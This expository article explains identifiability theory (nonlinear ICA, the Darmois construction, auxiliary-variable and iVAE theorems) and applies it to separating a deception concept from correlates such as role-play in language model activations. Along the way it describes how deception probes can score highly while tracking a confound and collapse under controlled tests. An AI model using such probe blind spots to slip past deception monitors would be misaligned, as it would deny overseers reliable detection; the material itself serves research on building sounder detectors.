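# Identifying a concept's representation apart from its correlates in language models

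## What it means to identify a concept's representation

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers to predict the next word. The vector for a given token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer is called an activation. Interpretability researchers often search activations for concepts, such as whether a review is positive, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Identifying a concept's representation means finding the part of the activation that carries the concept, rather than something that tends to occur with it. The theory comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) and causal representation learning. Nonlinear ICA studies when one can recover independent signals from complicated mixtures of them, and causal representation learning studies the same problem for signals that may influence one another.

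The practical need is clearest in work on detecting deception. The usual detector is a probe, a simple and nearly always linear classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

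A probe can score highly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes told the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a role-play instruction and no true answer did, so a detector of role-play would have scored perfectly. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same role-play instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. Two others barely changed, though the first set of scores had not distinguished them from the probes that failed.

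More data of the same kind would not have helped either. Jayabahu shows why with a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, meaning the one the task calls for. Training a probe on these trials to predict the truth therefore gives the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer, and no number of ally trials can show which of the two it detects. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

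### Latent variables, activations and features

The theory assumes that unobserved quantities, called latent variables, generate the data. Whether a speaker intends to deceive is one such variable. A concept is a latent variable, or a small set of them, that people can name and want to read or change. A correlate of a concept is another latent variable that tends to vary with it in a given dataset. For example, role-play may correlate with deception in one dataset but not in another.

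The mixing function is the unknown map from latent variables to what one observes. In *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) write the standard noise-free model as x = f(s), where s is the latent variables, x is the data and f is an invertible nonlinear function. For a language model's activations, the mixing function is two maps applied in sequence. The first takes latent variables to a text, and the second, which the network computes, takes the text to an activation.

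One pair of concepts will serve as the running example: deception, c₁, and role-play, c₂. Suppose that an activation h depends on them as

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed vectors of the same length as h. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, assume this form for all concepts at once, z = Ac, under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Two concepts are of course far too few. Joshi and colleagues expect many more concepts than an activation has dimensions, and whether deception is a single variable at all is open to dispute. The pair is still enough to show most of what can go wrong.

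Besides probes, researchers use steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study activations. A steering vector is added to activations to change the model's behaviour. The common recipe, described in *AutoLexSteer* (2026), is to average the activations over prompts that have the concept, subtract the average over prompts that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. An SAE is a separate network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. A feature is how strongly one dictionary vector is present in a text's activations. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, but Joshi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this without further assumptions, and a feature may mix several concepts.

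### Identifiability and its grades

Let θ stand for everything unknown about how the data came about: the mixing function and the distribution of the latent variables. Each θ implies a distribution p_θ(x) over observable data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call the model identifiable if, for any two candidates θ and θ′,

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x implies θ = θ′.

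If two different candidates produce the same distribution, even a learner with unlimited data cannot tell which is correct. The definition concerns what a perfect learner could conclude, so it does not depend on sample size, architecture or training method.

In its strict form, the condition almost never holds, because data cannot determine the order of the latent variables or the units they are measured in. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore replace the equality θ = θ′ with an equivalence, θ ~ θ′, that ignores specified differences. Results in this field differ mainly in how many differences the equivalence ignores.

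The strictest form of identification in common use leaves only permutation and scaling undetermined, so each learned variable equals one true latent variable times a constant, in unknown order. Theorems about nonlinear mixing often give a slightly weaker result, in which each learned variable is an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of one true variable and doesn't mix in any other concept. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) takes this version as the simplest and most interpretable case.

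Block identifiability recovers groups of latent variables. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines a block as identified when an invertible function relates the learned block to the true one. The learned block then contains all the information in the true block and nothing else, but the variables inside it may be scrambled in any invertible way. This is enough for detecting deception if deception has its own block, but it does not help if role-play shares that block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that block identifiability also does not guarantee that an intervention means the same thing in different representations. Two equally valid learners may scramble the same block differently, in which case setting a coordinate to 1 produces a different state of the world for each learner.

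Linear identifiability determines the variables c only up to an invertible linear map, so the learned variables are ĉ = Lc for some invertible matrix L. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses the term for two learned representations of the same data that are equal up to such a matrix.

This sounds close to success and is not, if the aim is to isolate one concept. Take the learned variables

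ĉ₁ = c₁ + c₂ and ĉ₂ = c₁ − c₂.

The map is linear and invertible, so this answer is correct under a theorem at the linear grade. The activation is unchanged and can be written as h = ½(a₁ + a₂)ĉ₁ + ½(a₁ − a₂)ĉ₂. Yet ĉ₁ rises equally with deception and with role-play, and steering along its vector raises both. No information is lost, because half the sum of ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ is c₁. But finding that combination requires labels that distinguish deception from role-play, and those labels are in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

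Experiments with known concepts usually score a method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Khemakhem and colleagues compute the correlation between every learned variable and every true one, find the one-to-one matching with the highest correlations, and average over the matched pairs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to language models, but takes the best-correlated feature for each concept instead. Either way, a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to permutation and scaling. If c₁ and c₂ have equal variance and no correlation, the sum-and-difference answer above scores 0.71, even though it loses no information. If they have correlation 0.8, the sum alone has correlation 0.95 with each of them, which is one reason to treat high scores with care.

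### Reading a concept and changing it

Even if we knew a₁ and a₂ exactly, we would have two candidates for "the deception direction". One is a₁, the direction that changes deception, because adding it to the activation raises c₁ by one unit and leaves c₂ unchanged. The other is the vector w used to read deception, whose inner product with h must equal c₁, which requires w·a₁ = 1 and w·a₂ = 0. Within the plane that a₁ and a₂ span, w points the same way as a₁ only when a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular.

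The distinction between a filter and a pattern comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best way to read the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). Someone who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would wrongly place it in both sensors, and Haufe and colleagues warn of a surgeon who cuts on that basis. They call the vector used to read the signal, (1, −1), a filter, and the vector along which the signal enters the data, (1, 0), a pattern.

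If deception replaces the brain signal and role-play replaces the heartbeat, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), the perfect probe for deception is (1, −1). This vector equals 2a₁ − a₂, so adding it as a steering vector would raise deception by two units and lower role-play by one.

Trained networks behave in a similar way. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial concepts such as timestamps into images so that they could compute the concept's true direction in an image classifier. Across three datasets, the weights of a linear classifier separated the two classes better, but the difference between the class means was closer to the true direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied language models using a continuous family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of class means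 and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction suited to classification, and a large λ gives the difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding fixed how much each intervention disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. Nobody knows the true direction of truthfulness in these models, so the result ranks directions by their effect but cannot show that any of them is a₁.

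There is good reason for the caution. A difference of means removes distracting signals that are independent of the label, as they were in the simulations of Pahde and colleagues. It does nothing about signals that come with the label. *AutoLexSteer* warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing as well as in the intended concept. Let c₁ and c₂ each be 0 or 1, and suppose that role-play is present in 90% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest ones. The mean activation is a₁ + 0.9a₂ over the deceptive texts and 0.1a₂ over the honest ones. The difference is

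a₁ + 0.8a₂.

A steering vector made this way adds 0.8 units of role-play for every unit of deception. Collecting more texts in the same proportions only estimates the wrong vector more precisely. If role-play were equally common in both sets of texts, the vector would have no role-play component.

A probe picks up the correlate by another route. Suppose now that c₁ and c₂ are continuous, with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and that each has an axis of its own in the activation, so that no awkward angle between a₁ and a₂ is to blame. Each axis also carries independent noise of variance 1, which in a real network would include the traces of many other concepts. The weights (w₁, w₂) of the best linear predictor of c₁ satisfy

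2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 and 0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8.

With unlimited data, the probe's weights would be about 0.40 on the deception axis and 0.24 on the role-play axis. Using the role-play axis is justified here because the deception axis is an unreliable measurement of deception, and role-play supplies extra evidence about it. Together the two axes explain about 60% of the variance in c₁, against 50% for the deception axis alone. On data where deception and role-play are uncorrelated, however, the squared correlation between this probe's score and c₁ drops to 37%, while the deception axis alone still gives 50%.

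Without noise, the 2s in the equations become 1s, and the weights are 1 and 0. Imperfect correlation therefore doesn't distort the probe's weights when the measurement has no noise. It still affects the difference of means, which contains 0.8a₂ with or without noise. If the correlation reaches 1, both noise-free equations become w₁ + w₂ = 1, and every split of the weight between deception and role-play predicts equally well, as in Jayabahu's perfect aliasing.

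Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data turns it into a pattern. In the noisy example, this turns (0.40, 0.24) into (1, 0.8), or a₁ + 0.8a₂, the same contaminated direction that the difference of means produced. The conversion corrects for noise and overlapping directions, but it cannot remove a correlation already in the data.

### Latent variables behind text and functions of a network

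Discussions of identifiability often merge two questions. One is whether the data determine the latent variables behind the text. The other is which function of a given network's activations should count as a concept's representation. Mueller and colleagues draw a related contrast between causal representation learning, which tries to learn a representation from scratch, and interpretability, which starts from a large, already trained network.

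The two questions can have different answers. Even if the data determine c₁ and c₂ completely, a particular network might encode them along parallel vectors, with a₂ a multiple of a₁, and then no linear probe on that layer can tell deception from role-play. Conversely, a network might keep c₁ and c₂ on separate directions even if text alone can't separate them, and well-chosen labelled examples would then find those directions. The linear identifiability of Roeder and colleagues concerns only the question about networks, since it compares learned representations with one another and not with true latent variables.

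Theorems about data distributions also cannot establish whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) treat the subspaces their probes pick out as "operational definitions" of concepts, meaning directions from which one can extract information about the concept. They add that being able to decode a concept does not imply that the model relies on it. For example, a direction could track deception perfectly on every text tested and still play no part in producing a deceptive answer.

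## Why observed data alone cannot identify latent concepts

Suppose a researcher has unlimited unlabeled data and wants to recover deception and role-play from its statistics alone. Whether this is possible depends mostly on the mixing function, which maps the latent variables to the data. If the function is linear and the latent variables are independent, they can be recovered under fairly mild conditions. If it can be any smooth invertible function, even independent latent variables cannot be recovered.

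### Linear mixing

Linear ICA assumes that the observed data are x = As, where the sources s are independent of one another and the matrix A is unknown. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, framed the task as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as close to independent as possible. Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the order, scale and offset of the sources can never be determined. By the classical theorem, these are the only ambiguities if at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

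The case of two sources with variance 1 shows why Gaussian sources are an exception. The covariance matrix of the data has three distinct entries, while A has four unknowns, so the covariance leaves an angle undetermined. A researcher can always transform the data so that the two variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the true sources are then some rotation (possibly with a flip) of the result. But the joint density of two independent Gaussian sources is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves this density unchanged, so the data cannot determine the angle.

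For other distributions the angle does leave a trace. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for smooth densities, which for two sources comes down to one derivative. Let q₁ and q₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities, and rotate the sources by an angle θ to get y₁ and y₂. If y₁ and y₂ are also independent, their joint log density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. Working out that derivative gives

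sin θ cos θ (q₂″(s₂) − q₁″(s₁)) = 0.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, q₁″(s₁) must equal q₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂. That can only happen if both are the same constant, and a log density with a constant second derivative is Gaussian. So if at least one source is not Gaussian, any rotation that mixes the two produces dependent variables.

One can find the angle by looking for the least Gaussian combination. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2001) uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If w₁² + w₂² = 1, the kurtosis of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is w₁⁴ times the kurtosis of s₁ plus w₂⁴ times that of s₂. For two uniform sources, this is −1.2 when the combination is a single source and −0.6 when it is an equal mixture. Rotating the data until the kurtosis is as far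 from zero as possible therefore recovers a source.

Activations have the linear form that independent component analysis assumes, h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂, but the concepts in them are not always independent. Deception and role-play are hard to separate because they occur together, so a method that looks for independent components will return something other than these two concepts. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens the assumption to pairwise mean independence (roughly, knowing one source does not change the expected value of another), but under that condition non-Gaussian sources no longer guarantee a unique answer.

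### The Darmois construction

When the mixing function is nonlinear, assuming that the latent variables are independent does not help identify them, even if the assumption is true. The statistician Georges Darmois showed this in the early 1950s with a construction that works on almost any data.

Take two observed continuous variables, x₁ and x₂. Keep x₁ as it is, and replace each value of x₂ with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among all data points that have the same x₁. In symbols,

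z = F(x₂ | x₁),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of x₂ given x₁. Whatever the value of x₁, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z is independent of x₁. No information is lost either, because x₁ and z together determine x₂. The pair (x₁, z) is therefore a perfectly good set of independent components. But x₁ is just whatever the first measurement happened to record, which could be an equal mixture of deception and role-play.

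Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out that one could also start by replacing x₁ with some other function of x₁ and x₂, so nearly any mixture can pass as an independent component. Knowing the distributions of the true sources would not help, because one can stretch x₁ and z separately until they have those distributions. With more than two variables, one ranks each variable among the points that agree on all the earlier ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that processing the variables in a different order gives a different solution.

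Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. According to Hälvä and colleagues, these solutions have no trivial relation to one another, so the ambiguity is much worse than not knowing the order or units of the sources.

### Rotating the sources

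Another construction brings the Gaussian rotation back, and makes it easy to calculate how badly the answer can go wrong. Let s₁ be the degree of deception in a text and s₂ the degree of role-play, and suppose that they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. First turn each source into a Gaussian variable:

g₁ = Φ⁻¹(s₁) and g₂ = Φ⁻¹(s₂).

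Then rotate by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and u₂ = (g₂ − g₁)/√2.

Finally, map back to the original scale:

s₁′ = Φ(u₁) and s₂′ = Φ(u₂).

For a text with s = (0.9, 0.5), the Gaussian values are (1.28, 0), the rotated values are (0.91, −0.91), and the new sources are (0.82, 0.18).

The new sources are again independent and uniform, because rotating two independent standard Gaussians gives two more. Let T be the whole procedure, so that s′ = T(s). If the function f produces each text from s, then applying the inverse of T and then f to s′ produces the same text. The two models have the same texts and the same source distribution, but they assign different levels of deception to each text. The variable u₁ has correlation 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both g₁ and g₂, so the supposed deception variable depends on role-play as much as on deception. (On the uniform scale, the correlations are about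 0.69.) The data cannot rule out other angles either. For example, a rotation of 10 degrees gives a variable with correlation 0.98 with one Gaussian source and 0.17 with the other.

Linear ICA avoids the problem because Φ and its inverse are nonlinear. If f is linear, then f composed with the inverse of T is nonlinear, so the linearity assumption excludes it.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this kind of example into a theorem. The paper calls a representation disentangled if changing a single latent variable changes a single learned variable. Theorem 1 states that, for any set of two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends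 on every entry of z almost everywhere.

The proof follows the steps above in any number of dimensions. It maps each latent variable to a uniform one and then to a Gaussian, multiplies by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and maps back. One such matrix is I − 2vvᵀ for a suitable unit vector v, and varying v gives the infinite family. If a method finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to z, the same representation is entangled with respect to f(z), and the observed data cannot determine which set of variables is the true one.

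The theorem requires a density, so it does not cover yes-or-no variables, but these can have the same problem. In Jayabahu's game, a model must report a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. If the bit is equally often 0 and 1 with each kind of partner, so is the prescribed answer. The true bit and the prescribed answer then have the same joint distribution with the partner, and each can be worked out from the other once the partner is known. Without labels or some restriction on the model, there is no basis for choosing the true bit over the prescribed answer as the latent variable.

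### Correlated latent variables

Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent latent variables, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. For Gaussian variables this is easy to check. Suppose deception and role-play each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that their covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Any matrix L with LΣLᵀ = Σ turns them into new variables with the same distribution. There is one such matrix for every rotation or reflection Q, namely L = Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2): it removes the correlation, applies Q, and puts the correlation back. One choice gives

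c₁′ = c₂ and c₂′ = 1.6c₂ − c₁.

The variance of c₂′ is 2.56 + 1 − 2.56 = 1, and its covariance with c₁′ is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, as required. But c₁′ is purely role-play, and c₂′ has a correlation of only 0.28 with deception, so the new pair is not the original pair in a different order. The activation a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ becomes (1.6a₁ + a₂)c₁′ − a₁c₂′, which is the same vector for every text. Knowing the exact correlation between the two concepts in advance would not rule out the new pair.

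This example needs only linear functions because the variables are Gaussian. For other continuous distributions, one can use the Darmois construction to convert the correlated variables into independent Gaussians, rotate them, and convert them back. The mixing function then has to compensate for a nonlinear change, so this version works only if the mixing function is unrestricted.

### The 2019 study of disentanglement methods

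When Locatello and colleagues published their theorem, many researchers believed that the right training objective could produce disentangled representations without labels. The leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Khemakhem and colleagues later argued that these models were not identifiable, because they gave the latent variables a distribution that did not depend on anything observed.

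Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods on seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six strengths of the term meant to encourage disentanglement and 50 random seeds for each setting, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a model with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings if its seed was luckier.

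The researchers also could not find a way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other quantities available during training showed no clear relation to disentanglement. In another test, they took the settings that had scored best on one dataset and used them on a different one. With the same measure of disentanglement, this did at least as well as picking a model at random in only 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion about labels.

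We would expect the seed to have a large effect if several solutions satisfy the objective equally well. But the observed effect is weaker evidence than the theorem, because training can also give uneven results for other reasons, such as getting stuck in a poor solution. The study used small networks and mostly synthetic images, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. Choosing between runs is a more general problem, because without labels a researcher may not be able to tell a good representation from a bad one.

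### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility result applies to a learner that sees only unlabelled samples and allows any mixing function. It does not show that a language model lacks a clean direction for deception, or that no unsupervised method will ever find one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the theorem ignores whatever structure real data may have. A method with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others, might settle on the true variables rather than a rotated version. However, the bias has to match how the data were generated, and the data alone cannot confirm that it does.

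Restricting the mixing function, for example to linear or conformal (angle-preserving) maps, can be enough to identify the latent concepts. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites a proof of identifiability up to trivial changes for conformal maps. There is no obvious reason why the map from a speaker's intentions to a text would preserve angles, so the conformal restriction offers little help with deception.

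The theorem also does not apply when labels are available. A researcher who has reliable labels for deception, on texts where role-play varies separately, can simply train a predictor of deception.

Most later theorems keep a flexible mixing function and add one of three kinds of information: auxiliary variables, interventions or matched pairs, and sparsity. An auxiliary variable, such as a dataset index, changes the distribution of the latent variables, so rotated variables that look independent in one dataset will usually not look independent in all of them. Interventions and matched pairs allow comparisons between texts that differ in a single concept. If only role-play changes between two texts, only one of the true variables changes, but both of the rotated variables in the 45-degree example change. Sparsity assumptions favour explanations in which few concepts are active, few change,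 or each affects only a few observed quantities. Mixing the concepts usually makes an explanation less sparse.

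## Theorems that use auxiliary variables and labelled datasets

A single unlabelled dataset could not rule out a 45-degree rotation of deception and role-play. Suppose a researcher adds a second dataset in which the Gaussian variable for deception, g₁, has variance 4 instead of 1, while the one for role-play, g₂, still has variance 1. The rotated variables (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and (g₂ − g₁)/√2 are independent in the first dataset but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. If the researcher assumes that the true variables are independent in both datasets, they can reject the rotation.

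Here the dataset index is the auxiliary variable u, and the mixing function is the same in both datasets. The rotated variables stay independent if both variances rise to 4, or if both variances remain at 1 and only the mean of g₁ shifts, so neither change helps identify the latent variables. Most of the work behind these theorems is finding which changes are enough.

### Time-contrastive and generalized contrastive learning

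Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, developed the idea for time series. They cut a series into segments and train a neural network to predict which segment a data point came from. The network computes a vector of features h(x), and its last layer gives segment τ the score w_τ·h(x) + b_τ. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and segments of equal length, the scores converge to

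w_τ·h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where p_τ is the density of the data in segment τ. The mixing function multiplies the density at x by the same factor in every segment, so the factor cancels. What remains depends only on how the latent variables changed between segments.

A deception probe is also a classifier, so the same equation describes the best it can do. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 within each dataset. Both average 0 in the honest texts, and they average 1 and 0.8 in the deceptive ones. The log-density ratio is then

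c₁ + 0.8c₂ − 0.82,

so even a perfect classifier responds to role-play. One comparison gives one equation in two unknowns. A third dataset, with role-play higher by one unit and deception back at 0, adds the ratio c₂ − 0.5, and the two ratios together contain all the information about both concepts. But the researcher sees only the ratios and not the coefficients, and so cannot tell which combination of them is deception.

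Hyvärinen and Morioka's theorem has the same form. They assume that the log density of each latent variable is a fixed function q(cᵢ) times a coefficient λᵢ(τ), plus a constant, and that only the coefficient changes between segments. The changes must be different enough for the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) to have rank n, which requires at least n + 1 segments. Then q(c₁), …, q(cₙ) equal an invertible linear function of the network's features. Linear ICA can undo this linear map because the q(cᵢ) are independent and not Gaussian. Since q is usually something like a square or an absolute value, this recovers the size of each variable but not its sign. They prove that the sign can also be recovered for such functions, but expect the procedure in their proof to be hard to carry out.

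They tried the method on 20 simulated sources whose scale changed every 512 time points. The classifier beat chance but became harder to train as they added layers to the mixing network. The theorem assumes an optimal classifier, so strongly nonlinear mixing can weaken the guarantee in practice even when the data are rich enough.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) replaces the time segment with any observed variable u that affects the latent variables, such as a class label, the recent past of a series, or the text that accompanies an image. A classifier learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. The method assumes that the n latent variables are independent given u, and that u changes them in enough different ways. The second condition concerns the first and second derivatives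 of each latent variable's log density given u, which together form a vector of 2n numbers. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the 2n differences between the first value's vector and the others are linearly independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the Assumption of Variability, and describe it as the only one of their conditions that is not weak or natural. When the conditions hold, the method recovers each latent variable up to an invertible function, with no linear map left to undo.

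The auxiliary variable u must also come from outside the data, because independence can fail if u is a function of x. For example, suppose deception and role-play each occur in half of all texts, independently of each other, and an automatic judge flags every text that contains at least one of them. Among the flagged texts, the two have a correlation of −0.5, since a flagged text without role-play must contain deception. Any label that another model assigns after reading the text carries this risk.

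### The iVAE theorem

Khemakhem and colleagues connected these results to variational autoencoders by letting the distribution of the latent variables depend on u. They called the result the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The data are x = f(c) plus independent noise, and the latent variables have the density

p(c | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(cᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ)).

This is an exponential family. Its log density is linear in fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, and only their coefficients λᵢⱼ depend on u. Each latent variable has k statistics. A Gaussian has two, c and c², if its mean and variance both change with u, and one, c², if only its variance does.

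The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent given u and follow the exponential-family form. It also assumes that the mixing function is injective, so no two sets of latent values produce the same noise-free data. There must be nk + 1 values of u, labelled u₀ to u_nk, for which the nk × nk matrix L with columns λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) is invertible. The remaining assumptions are technical conditions on the noise and on the smoothness and linear independence of the statistics. For deception and role-play with changing means and variances, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five datasets.

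The conclusion is that any two models that fit the data in every dataset satisfy

T(c) = A T̃(c̃) + b,

where T(c) is the vector of all nk statistics, the tilde marks the second model, and A is an invertible matrix.

The proof follows the same steps as the classifier example. After removing the noise, write the log density of the data with the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x | u) = log |det J(x)| + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(cᵢ) + λ(u)·T(c) − log Z(u),

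where c = f⁻¹(x), J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹, and Z is the product of the Zᵢ. The first two terms do not depend on u, so they disappear on subtracting the equation for u₀:

log p(x | u_l) − log p(x | u₀) = (λ(u_l) − λ(u₀))·T(c) + constant.

The left side depends only on the data, so the right side must be the same for both models. Equating the two right sides for l = 1, …, nk gives nk linear equations, which in matrix form are LᵀT(c) = L̃ᵀT̃(c̃) + constant. Since L is invertible, T(c) = AT̃(c̃) + constant, where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ. A further step uses the linear independence of the statistics to show that A is also invertible.

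This result establishes only linear identifiability, and it applies to the variables' statistics rather than the variables themselves. Whether a stronger result holds depends on the family of distributions. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, given some extra smoothness, each variable can be recovered separately if it has at least two statistics or a single non-monotonic one.

Variance changes show why a non-monotonic statistic helps. Suppose that a rival model mixes the two concepts, so that

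c̃₁² = αc₁² + βc₂² + γ

with α and β both nonzero. The left side has zero slope wherever c̃₁ = 0, which happens along an entire curve, since c̃₂ can still take any value. But the slope of the right side is zero only at the single point c₁ = c₂ = 0. The equation can't hold unless α or β is zero, which means that c̃₁ depends on only one of the true concepts.

Gaussian variables can't be separated this way if only their means change. Their sufficient statistic is c itself, which has no turning point, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear ambiguity remains. Suppose a researcher collects one dataset with more deception and another with more role-play, with nothing else different. If the variables are Gaussian, the researcher could rotate the recovered variables by any angle and fit the data equally well. If they were non-Gaussian, linear ICA could undo the rotation. Knowing in advance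 that the first dataset changed only deception would also solve the problem, because the log-density ratio would then be a multiple of c₁ plus a constant.

The assumption of independence given u matters less for the first half of the argument, which gives the linear result, than for the second, which separates the variables. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that the linear result follows from the exponential-family form alone, even if the latent variables are dependent. For the second half, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the product form of iVAE cannot represent dependence between latent variables within a dataset. If role-play tends to accompany deception within every dataset, the model is wrong no matter how many datasets there are.

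According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also assumes ideal training: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the exact distribution of the latent variables given the data, and an optimizer that finds the global optimum. Not all versions of the result need a variational autoencoder. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) studied models that score a pair (x, u) by the inner product of two learned feature vectors, and proved that mild conditions fix the features up to order and scale.

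### Datasets as noisy filters

iVAE recovers the whole latent space, so the number of datasets grows with the total number of latent variables, which for language could be in the thousands. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only the n concepts of interest and leave the rest alone.

They assume that x = f(z), where f is injective and differentiable but otherwise arbitrary. The vector z does not have to list the true causes of the text. A one-dimensional concept, which they call an atom, is a linear function of z, cᵢ = wᵢ·z, and the vectors w₁, …, wₙ must be linearly independent. Larger concepts are sets of atoms.

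The data consist of a base dataset, whose latent distribution p(z) can be anything, and several concept datasets, which come from filtering the base. Imagine searching a large pool of texts for those with deception level b. Judgements of deception are noisy, so texts with nearby levels also get through. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the filtered dataset has the density

p_e(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(c₁ − b)²/2σ²).

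A dataset that filters on several concepts has one such factor for each. Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms gives

log p_e(z) − log p(z) = (b/σ²)c₁ − c₁²/(2σ²) + constant.

The base distribution no longer appears, so the concepts may depend on one another in any way. Suppose that deception and role-play are Gaussian in the base, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and that we filter for deception around b = 2 with σ = 1. The texts that pass average 1 on deception and 0.8 on role-play. The difference of mean activations between the filtered and base datasets is therefore a₁ + 0.8a₂, the same contaminated vector as before. But the log-density ratio, 2c₁ − c₁²/2 plus a constant, contains no role-play term.

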